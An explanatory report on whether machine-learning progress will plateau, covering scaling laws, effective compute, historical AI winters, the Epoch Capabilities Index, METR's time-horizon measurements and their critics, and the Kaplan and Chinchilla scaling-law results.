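# Will progress in machine learning plateau? The arguments for and against a coming wall

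## What a plateau would be, and what drives progress

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs acquire their abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its best-known products, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have improved quickly for several years, and much of the improvement has come from scale. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the intergovernmental OECD, reports that since 2010 developers have more than quadrupled the *training compute* of their leading models each year, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The training data grew 2.6-fold a year over the same period. No input can grow this fast indefinitely, and researchers disagree about what will happen to the models when the growth slows.

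### Plateau, wall and diminishing returns

A *plateau* is a period of years in which capabilities improve much more slowly than before, whatever the cause. A *wall* is a limit on one input or method, beyond which adding more of it helps little or not at all. *Diminishing returns* means that each further unit of input brings a smaller gain than the last. These are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

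The limit on the length of training runs is a good example of a wall that need not cause a plateau. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It also argues that runs longer than about nine months are economically sub-optimal, and on the present trend developers will reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but developers who cannot usefully train for longer can keep total compute growing as before if they train on enough additional chips at once.

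Returns can also diminish while progress stays steady. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a model's score on some test. Starting from one unit of compute, the first ten points require nine more units, the next ten require 90, and the ten after that require 900, so each additional unit adds less to the score. But a developer whose compute grows tenfold every year still gains ten points every year.

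Real models behave roughly like this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, a tenfold increase in training compute tends to bring a predictable improvement, and this pattern has held across a millionfold range of model sizes. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a pattern a *scaling law*. It describes past data and could fail at scales that nobody has tried. While it holds, diminishing returns will slow progress only if the inputs stop growing fast enough to offset them.

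A plateau could come without a wall if investors lost patience and stopped paying for larger training runs while every technical route was still open. Sometimes a wall does cause a plateau. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

### How developers make and run a model

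A modern model is a neural network, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called *parameters*, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training means adjusting the parameters.

*Pretraining* comes first. Developers feed the network trillions of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its error on that token is −ln p. The error is about 2.08 if the network gave the right token one chance in eight, and 0.69 if it gave it one chance in two. The average of these errors is the *loss*, and lower is better. *Perplexity* expresses the loss on another scale. A loss of 2.08 is a perplexity of 8, as if the network were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the parameters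 slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable even for an ideal reader. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but a scaling law for loss forecasts prediction error, not the usefulness that paying customers care about.

The unit of computation is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Pretraining takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. These runs use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

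Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, and developers then refine the model in a second stage. An important method in this stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how the attempts score. The scores can come from people judging which answer is better or, for some tasks, from an automatic check. A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program can check quickly, such as a sum with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. Hobbs and colleagues expect the fastest progress on these tasks because a developer can run very large numbers of attempts without a person reading any of them.

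Using a trained model also takes computation, called *inference compute*. Producing a token takes one or two FLOP per parameter, so a 1,000-token answer from the 100-billion-parameter model above takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But training happens once, while inference is repeated for every question, and the amount of computation per question is adjustable. A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. If the chain runs to 50,000 tokens, the answer takes fifty times as much computation. This can improve the answers without changing the model's parameters. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces, a trained model did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it could compute for longer.

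According to the same assessment, improvements during 2025 came increasingly from the second training stage and from inference compute, and less from model size alone. A wall in pretraining, if there is one, would therefore block only one of several routes to improvement.

### Effective compute

A simple identity ties the main drivers of training together:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

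Training compute is spending (in dollars) times computation per dollar (in FLOP). *Algorithmic efficiency* measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, relative to a reference method. *Effective compute* is training compute times algorithmic efficiency. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives a simple example: if model A trains on twice the FLOP of model B and needs half the FLOP to reach a fixed level of performance, A has four times the effective compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real example of improved efficiency. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, but it scores higher on a range of benchmarks.

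Because the factors multiply, their growth rates do too. The table illustrates this with round numbers. In its top row, training compute grows fourfold a year, the product of a 1.4-fold improvement in hardware and a 2.9-fold increase in spending, while efficiency grows threefold.

| Illustrative case (growth per year) | Spending | Computation per dollar | Efficiency | Effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of earlier pace |
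|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows | 2.9x | 1.4x | 3x | 12x | 1.08 | 100% |
| Spending stops growing | 1x | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | 0.62 | 58% |
| Efficiency stops growing | 2.9x | 1.4x | 1x | 4x | 0.60 | 56% |
| Spending stops growing, efficiency slows | 1x | 1.4x | 2x | 2.8x | 0.45 | 41% |

If spending holds level, growth in effective compute drops from 12x to 4.2x a year. Under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain, so the pace of progress depends on the number of tenfold increases per year. That number falls to 58% of what it was, and a tenfold increase that used to take 11 months takes 19.

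The round numbers are close to current estimates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models is growing about fivefold a year. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older hardware figure of about 1.3x and puts efficiency gains at about 3x. With either hardware figure in the second row, the result stays between 55% and 60%.

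The efficiency figure matters more, and it may depend on the rest, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that test new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the rate of algorithmic progress as depending on the compute that goes into experiments and on the level algorithms have already reached, since ideas may get harder to find. If that is right, a freeze in spending eventually slows efficiency gains as well, and the bottom row of the table is more accurate than the second. The model treats compute as the only bottleneck and leaves out research labour, so it would be wrong if clever researchers, human or artificial, could make large advances on a fixed stock of chips.

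The identity does not include inference compute or data, though a larger run normally needs more data. It also does not guarantee that more effective compute will continue to increase capability.

There is no agreed threshold for a plateau, but Hobbs and colleagues describe two useful scenarios, both based on the length of task that a model can complete. In "progress slows", each doubling of that length takes 30% longer than before, which is 77% of the earlier pace. In "progress stalls", the length doubles once more from its 2025 level and then stays constant until 2030. If capability keeps step with effective compute, a spending freeze would leave progress at 58% of its earlier pace, which is slower than the first scenario but much faster than the second. Most people would probably call that a slowdown rather than a plateau.

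### Technical plateaus and AI winters

An *AI winter* is a slump in funding and interest, and the field has had two large ones, usually dated 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. In 1973 James Lighthill, whom the British Parliament had asked to evaluate the field, reported that AI had failed to reach its "grandiose objectives" and that many of its best algorithms would break down outside toy problems. Afterwards AI research survived at only a few British universities. In the United States the military research agency DARPA turned towards projects with near-term uses, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth three million dollars a year for a speech system that understood English only when the words came in a particular order. By 1985 corporations were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, much of it on expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as explicit rules, and on special computers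 to run AI software. The second slump began in 1987, when general-purpose workstations overtook those computers and a half-billion-dollar industry collapsed within a year. The expert systems also turned out to be brittle and expensive to maintain. The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that research itself shrank in the 1970s, pointing out that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978.

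Haigh's figures illustrate why a technical plateau, which is a stall in what the methods deliver, should be distinguished from a winter, which is a drop in what people will pay for. Either can occur without the other. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, allow for capabilities stalling while investment is high. But the two are probably more closely linked now than they were in the 1970s, because spending on computation helps produce better models. A winter today would directly slow the growth of effective compute, and a plateau that disappointed investors could cause a winter.

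### The main positions

Those who expect progress to continue steadily think that money, chips and better methods will keep effective compute growing at roughly its recent rate until at least 2030, and that capabilities will grow with it. Others expect a slowdown when the supply of data, electricity, chips or capital falls short of demand. Some critics of current methods expect a stall unless researchers find new ones, because they think today's models lack abilities, such as learning continually from experience, that no amount of scaling will provide. Others expect acceleration through *research automation*, in which AI systems do some or all of the work of developing better ones.

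The disagreement about inputs is mostly about the first two factors in the identity. Epoch AI points out, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, and that once the top companies hold a much larger share of the total, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips. Those who expect research to be automated think algorithmic efficiency could in principle rise fast enough to make up for slower growth elsewhere. Critics of current methods doubt that more effective compute will keep producing the abilities that matter, so better figures for spending or chips would not answer their objection.

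Official scenario exercises divide the possibilities similarly. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has trajectories in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, but no separate trajectory for a stall. Hobbs and colleagues include a stall, but they also list an argument against it. Even if scaling yields less than expected, the past record suggests that at least some useful algorithmic innovations are likely within five years. They assign no probabilities to their four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the rate of progress.

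## Whether a slowdown shows in the measurements

Researchers rely mainly on two measures of AI progress. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gives each model a single score from its results on many *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *time horizon*, from the Berkeley non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Neither measure shows a slowdown up to November 2026. But both depend largely on tasks that a program can score, and AI companies' records of their own work suggest that models are much less able than the benchmarks imply.

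### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would favour whichever model took the easiest tests. Epoch AI instead estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores under this formula:

expected score = σ(a × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

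The function σ is an S-shaped curve, called a *logistic* or *sigmoid* curve, that rises from 0 to 1. The constant a sets how steeply a benchmark's score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index can include harder benchmarks later, as long as some models have been tested on both the new benchmarks and the older ones. Benjamin Todd counted 37 benchmarks in the index in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130.

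The same formula explains why every single benchmark flattens in the end. Suppose ability rises by 14 points every year, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2:

| Year | Ability | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 2% | |
| 1 | 144 | 23% | 21 points |
| 2 | 158 | 83% | 60 points |
| 3 | 172 | 99% | 16 points |

On this benchmark alone, progress would appear to start slowly, leap and then plateau, although ability rose at the same rate throughout. Researchers call a benchmark near its ceiling *saturated*, and they write harder ones to replace it. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presented a benchmark of the same name in November, covering fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and the best model scored 12%. Low scores on new tests and near-perfect scores on old ones are equally poor guides to how fast models are improving.

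The ECI avoids this problem because benchmarks of different difficulty take over from one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 166, ahead of 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores rose 36 points in the little over two years from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These rates come from slightly different data and periods, so the difference between 14 and 16.4 is not good evidence of an acceleration, and it is certainly not evidence of a slowdown.

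Todd notes that Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to early 2024, when many people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

A combined score can hide uneven progress. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on the mathematics benchmarks, 170, but scores 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several metrics and found one in three. All three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration in WeirdML V2, a test on which models work without external tools. The acceleration may be narrow, or this result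 may mean very little, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, which is too short a record to detect most changes of pace.

### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score has no obvious meaning outside the benchmark, and METR designed the time horizon to fix this. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest were small pieces of everyday programming work, and Todd puts the longest at 30 hours. The researchers then gave the same tasks to the models and fitted a curve for each model:

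chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon measures task difficulty, and the model itself may need much less time than h, or more.

Researchers also use the 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A ratio that large means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. On that curve, doubling a task's length from 4 hours 49 minutes lowers the chance of success only from 50% to 40%.

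The 50% horizons of the leading models have grown as follows. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Implied doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
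| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | about 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval: 5 to 66) | 3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | roughly 16 hours | too uncertain to calculate |

METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days, about six and a half months, over the whole series since 2019. METR (2026) got the same figure in January 2026 after revising its tasks, though it reused the old values for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. The pace has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, interprets the new figures as growth of about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the original seven-month doubling time.

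The individual values are much less certain than the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of leading models rose through the range of one to four hours in 2025, and that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. A model that happened to be good at a few of them would have had a much longer measured horizon. METR's David Rein has described the measurements as "extremely noisy".

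METR's suite has also become saturated over time. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of 59 minutes, and the suite had plenty of harder tasks that it failed. By January 2026 METR needed longer tasks and added some, and it also removed flawed ones. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks in it. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes to estimate a horizon, and Opus 4.6 failed too few for METR to put a useful upper bound on its ability. The interval therefore stretched to 66 hours. Two months later, Mythos Preview was at the edge of what the suite could measure. Saturation made the time horizon more uncertain, whereas an ordinary percentage score would have appeared to plateau.

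Another problem with reading a pace of progress from the chart is that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 and o1. Their horizons have since doubled faster even though difficulty now rises more steeply, so on Fithian's scale the speed-up since 2024 would be larger than METR's chart suggests.

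However, Fithian's scale is only one of many possible scales. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature. If he is right, "exponential progress" and "hitting a wall" both describe a measure, and the underlying ability may be changing differently. This makes it hard to date a plateau precisely. But a large stall would still be hard to miss, because it would have to show up in measures that researchers built in quite different ways, and so far neither of the two main measures shows one.

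### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a new suite of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. The suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that ability has continued to grow exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time in METR's earlier chart at four months.

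Some observers had forecast a slower pace at about this time. *METR Time Horizons* expected that in 2026 or 2027 growth would fall from tenfold a year, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November results count against a stall, but they do not refute this forecast, because growth can stay exponential at a lower rate and the slowdown could still come in 2027.

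Models fell short of people on the more open-ended tasks, which test judgement. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

These results concern the level of ability. There is less evidence about the trend, but it suggests improvement. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, and a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". It is hard to infer a rate of progress from two verbal grades, and the higher one seems at odds with the finding that no design was useful. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a critic of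 many claims about AI, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them.

The update suggests that growth was still exponential in late 2026 on tasks with checkable answers. Models do worse on tasks that need judgement, and nobody has a long enough record to say how fast they are improving on those.

### Exponential or sigmoid?

A steady doubling time describes the past, and many things that grow exponentially at first level off later. In February 2026 Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data were at least as consistent with a coming plateau as with continued exponential growth. METR had considered a sigmoid curve and placed its *inflection point*, where growth in hours stops speeding up and starts to slow, far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of 15 leading models, from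 GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025, which had already passed. The sigmoid also fitted better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

The comparison of errors is weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised error in its logarithm. In the horizon itself, a 20% miss on a model with a 100-minute horizon counts 625 times as much as a 20% miss on one with a 4-minute horizon. A handful of recent models therefore determines which curve has the lower error, on a measure that METR did not fit its curve to minimise. The sigmoid also has one more parameter, and neither curve was tested on data outside its fit. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these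 problems and describe their aim as offering a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast.

They also proposed an explanation for why growth had looked exponential. In their second model, the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for each of two technologies. The first is the base model produced by pretraining and ordinary refinement, and the second is the ability to reason at length, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. They estimated that the base model passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would do so on 6 June 2026. They proved that a product of such curves, with inflection points at regular intervals, grows exponentially at first. Its percentage growth then slows as each technology matures, and it levels off after the last. If AI progresses this way, an exponential trend can continue only while researchers keep finding new technologies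 on the scale of reasoning.

#### How the predictions fared

Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid, which has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, has already failed. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of around 110 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it has to level off at roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that on METR's old suite, although with a very wide margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is 5 hours. Doubling times don't fit the curve either. A sigmoid's percentage growth at the inflection point is half its initial rate, so doubling times should have been more than twice as long after June 2025 as at the start, but they got shorter.

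The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. The models of early 2026 beat both forecasts. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours, it would have been under seven hours in April 2026, when Mythos Preview reached roughly 16. Only results since July can distinguish the two forecasts, and METR's November results show continued exponential growth on checkable tasks. METR changed the tasks in between, so the comparison is not exact, but a plateau that began in the summer should have been visible.

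However, this does not refute the underlying idea. Ge and colleagues could add a third technology with a later inflection point and the new curve would fit again, so the idea is difficult to test with horizon data alone. The remaining question is whether researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that only knowledge of the field can answer it.

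#### Why early data cannot settle it

A sigmoid and an exponential are nearly identical in their early stages. When x is well below zero, 1 + e^x is close to 1, so the sigmoid e^x/(1 + e^x) almost equals the exponential e^x. If the sigmoid is n doubling times from its inflection point, using the doubling time of its early growth, it is below the exponential by a fraction 1/(2^n + 1). The gap is 6% four doubling times before the inflection point, 20% two doubling times before it, 50% at the inflection point, and 80% two doubling times after it.

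The top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom. With errors that large, a 20% gap can't be detected, and even a 50% gap may not be detectable. Early data can determine the initial growth rate quite well, but they contain almost no information about the ceiling, and small changes in the last few points can change the estimated ceiling a lot. A good exponential fit up to 2026 therefore doesn't rule out a plateau in 2028, and the fact that a sigmoid can fit the data isn't evidence that a plateau is near.

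### Records of real work

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks designed as tests. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the results are almost no guide to performance in real jobs, and METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work gives him some support. A program must be able to score the tasks, so they are less open-ended. They involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with. Few require sparing use of a limited resource, and very few carry severe penalties for mistakes. Witkin also objects that the group of people whose completion times set the scale is small and unrepresentative.

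METR agrees with part of this. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new employee or freelancer who does not know the project, and it does not claim that a model with a two-hour horizon can do any intellectual task that takes such a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes follow-up work that found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths.

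OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is the most detailed published record of real use. It estimates how often the company's coding agents (models that carry out multi-step programming work with software tools) completed its researchers' tasks without help. The first two rows of this table give those estimates. The last two rows come from drawing METR's type of curve through them, taking each band of task lengths at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

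| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6x |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3x |

The implied horizons are rough, particularly at 80%, which is far outside the range of the two data points. But the improvement can be seen without fitting a curve. In October the agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a success rate of about a quarter to a third therefore more than doubled in seven months.

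OpenAI's averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users. iXBT also reports that OpenAI warns against attributing the whole change to better models, because employees may have changed the tasks they delegate. That could bias the trend either way. Progress will look too slow if employees come to trust the agents more and give them harder problems of the same nominal length, and too fast if employees learn what agents are good at and stop giving them tasks they can't do.

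#### Naam's argument

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam used these data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that OpenAI's agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at 80% success, after raising OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads it as showing about nine minutes. Benchmark-based estimates for the same success rate are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

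Naam's multiples depend on the benchmark horizons he uses. METR had not measured these models, so he inferred their horizons from the ECI, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. His multiples imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, while the longest 80% horizon on the version of METR's chart he reproduces is four hours, for Mythos Preview. Such inferences can easily be too high. Before METR tested Mythos Preview, Todd used a similar inference from Anthropic's index to predict a horizon of six hours. Against a horizon of four hours, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be a 15-fold gap, though this compares OpenAI's agents with another company's model.

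METR had also expected some gap. Its times are for people new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are experts in their own field, so a task METR would count as ten hours could count as one hour at OpenAI. If this accounts for a factor of ten, messiness, unclear goals and the other differences Witkin lists would have to explain the remaining three- to fourfold gap. Nobody has measured how much of the gap each of these causes.

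Other tests support Naam's point that high scores do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two models with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

But a gap in level is compatible with any rate of growth. If real horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would double equally often, and real work would be about five doublings behind, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam acknowledges this, noting that even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His more important claim is therefore that the gap is widening. He finds that, at 80% success, OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

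The table above supports him at 80%, where the implied horizon grew only 1.3-fold in seven months, while doubling every four months would have meant more than threefold growth. At 50% the implied horizon grew 2.6-fold, a doubling time of about five months, which is slower than the four months of METR's earlier chart but faster than its average since 2019. Growth differs between the two success rates because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which made the curve flatter. METR's tests have shown this pattern before. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. Within months, Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80%. The stall at high reliability was temporary in that case, though METR had revised its test suite in the meantime, and progress on real work may not follow the same pattern.

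The right success rate depends on the use. A researcher who can check a result in a minute and try again gets a lot from an agent that succeeds half the time. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs a success rate far above 80%, so Naam's slow trend is the relevant one there.

Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, cited a chart of Naam's in reply to a critic who had argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and RE-Bench (a set of research-engineering tasks) all point to very powerful AI soon. The chart is a fair objection to reading benchmark horizons as the length of job that a company can delegate, but a weaker objection to the claim that models are improving quickly. It is also not evidence of a plateau, because OpenAI's monthly record begins only in January 2026 and Google's covers one period. Without earlier years for comparison, these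 data can show that real work improves more slowly than benchmark scores, but not that its improvement has slowed.

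## Returns to larger pretraining runs

For most of the history of large language models, the standard way to improve them was to pretrain bigger networks on more text. Scaling laws describe how much this helps. They imply that, at the recent growth rate of training compute, the reducible part of a model's prediction error halves every two to three years. Whether that is slow depends on how prediction error relates to the tasks a model can do, and nobody has a reliable formula for that.

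### The scaling law for loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that much later work uses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The terms on the right describe different sources of error:

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training removes.
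- A/N^a is the extra loss from using a finite network. Even with perfect training, N parameters can capture only some of the patterns in text.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from finite training. The network sees only D tokens and makes a limited number of adjustments.

The terms that depend on N and D add up to the *reducible loss*. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from experiments as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the parameter term is 0.083, the data term is 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Making Chinchilla a thousand times larger without adding data could reduce this loss by at most 0.083. Scaling therefore works best when parameters and data grow together.

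### How Kaplan and Hoffmann arrived at their versions

An earlier version came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of whom worked at OpenAI. They trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When they plotted loss against compute with logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lay close to a straight line. A straight line on such a chart is a *power law*, which means that multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. For runs that divide their compute well between parameters and data, they found:

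L = (C₀/C)^0.050

Ten times the training compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The network's design mattered much less than its size. For example, a fortyfold change in the ratio of width to depth altered the loss by only a few percent. These results made larger runs look like a fairly safe investment, because a developer could expect improvement without a new idea.

Unlike Hoffmann's formula, this one has no E term, so the loss would approach zero if compute grew without limit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

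"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) concluded that most new compute should go into larger models. Under its recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that such models were far too large for their data. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between parameters and data in three ways. First, they trained each size of model for several different lengths and recorded which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Models that were too small or too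 large for a budget had higher losses, so the lowest point on the loss curve gave the best size. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses. All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2-fold.

Much of the disagreement came from the schedule for adjusting parameters during training. Developers normally make large adjustments at first and smaller ones later, and a run does best if the adjustments become small just as the data runs out. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for nearly all their models. To estimate how a shorter run would do, they took the loss partway through a long one, when the adjustments were still large. This made short runs look worse than they were and distorted the comparison between adding data and adding parameters. *Agentic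 Large Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes the error to extrapolating from unfinished runs. Many of Kaplan's models also had under 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in the trend that makes very small models a poor guide to large ones.

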